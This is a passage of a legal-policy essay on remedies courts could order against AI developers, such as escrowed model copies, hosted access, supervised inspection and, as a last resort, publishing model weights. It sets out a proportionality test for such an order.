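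A court can make deletion, unlike publication, reversible until an appeal ends. The developer stops using the model, and a third party keeps an encrypted copy. If the developer wins, it gets the model back and has lost only the income from those months. If it loses, the third party destroys the copy. In a privacy case, the third party would have to prevent anyone from accessing the copy, because it might contain the victims' information.

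Courts could use the Google judgment as a template for ordering licences or hosted access. Google must give approved competitors some of its data, which is like giving them a copy of a model. While they develop their own technology, it must also supply them with search results and advertisements, which is more like hosted access. If the appeals court reverses the judgment, Google can stop supplying results and demand the data back, but it can't remove what competitors have already learned from the data.

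A court could similarly require an AI developer to give competitors access to its model on the same terms as its own products. This would help a company that needs the model for an app more than one that wants to change the model in ways the developer does not allow. A competitor could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, so the court would have to limit such copying without making the service useless. Judges dislike setting prices, as Mehta admitted, and an expert committee might have to do much of that work.

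Supervised inspection suits people who need to know how a system treated them. Musser describes how companies have used trade secrecy to prevent scrutiny of algorithms that influence criminal proceedings. A defendant does not need the algorithm to be made public, because the court can let the defendant's expert examine it and test it on relevant cases under an order not to disclose its secrets. The expert's conclusions can be published without releasing the weights.

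In a case like Musk's, a judge could have an independent organisation hold a copy of the model that the plaintiff says the developer promised to publish until the case is decided. This deposit would keep publication possible if the developer deleted its own copy, without forcing publication before the trial.

### The best case for an order to publish

Most of these remedies depend on continued cooperation from a company that has already broken the law or its word. A developer ordered to host a model can make it slow, change it without notice or keep disputing the terms. The Google case has an expert committee to help with the remedies, but in May 2026 the parties still reported disputes about how provisions of the judgment fitted together. Publication needs much less supervision. Once independent experts have confirmed that the files work, the developer can no longer frustrate the order,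 because it cannot take the model back. This permanence is an advantage if the court was right to order publication.

Suppose a university consortium pays a developer to build a small speech-recognition model for languages that large companies neglect. The contract requires the developer to publish the weights. Instead, the developer sells hosted access and later switches the model off. A judge orders the developer to restore the service, but the developer lets it fail. The judge then orders the developer to license a copy to the universities, and it sends files that do not work. By then, people can download other speech models that are at least as capable of causing harm as this one.

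An order to publish could pass all four steps of the proportionality test in this case. It would enforce a lawful promise and give speakers of those languages the model that the universities paid for. Narrower orders have failed, and the added danger is small. Damages might let the universities build another model, but that could take several years, and the first developer may be the only one with the necessary recordings.

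Before making such an order, a court should be satisfied that:

- The developer committed a proven wrong, and publishing this model would repair it. A general wish to punish the developer is not enough.
- Narrower orders have failed, or there is specific evidence that they would fail.
- Independent experts have tested the model after removing its safeguards and found that it adds little risk to what people can already download. They should also have checked it for private data.
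- The order names the components to publish and does not automatically extend to later models.
- Every appeal has ended, and the court has dealt with any claim for compensation.

If a judge must try narrower orders first, a developer could benefit from obstructing each one in turn. The judge can reduce this problem by setting short deadlines and daily fines, and by requiring the developer to deposit a working copy with a third party at the start. If the developer then obstructs a licence, the third party can deliver the files.

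If the model fails the danger test, the court can leave the copy on deposit and have experts test it again a year later. By then, other developers may have published equally capable models, or defenders may have dealt with the danger. In the meantime, the developer can pay the universities for the delay.
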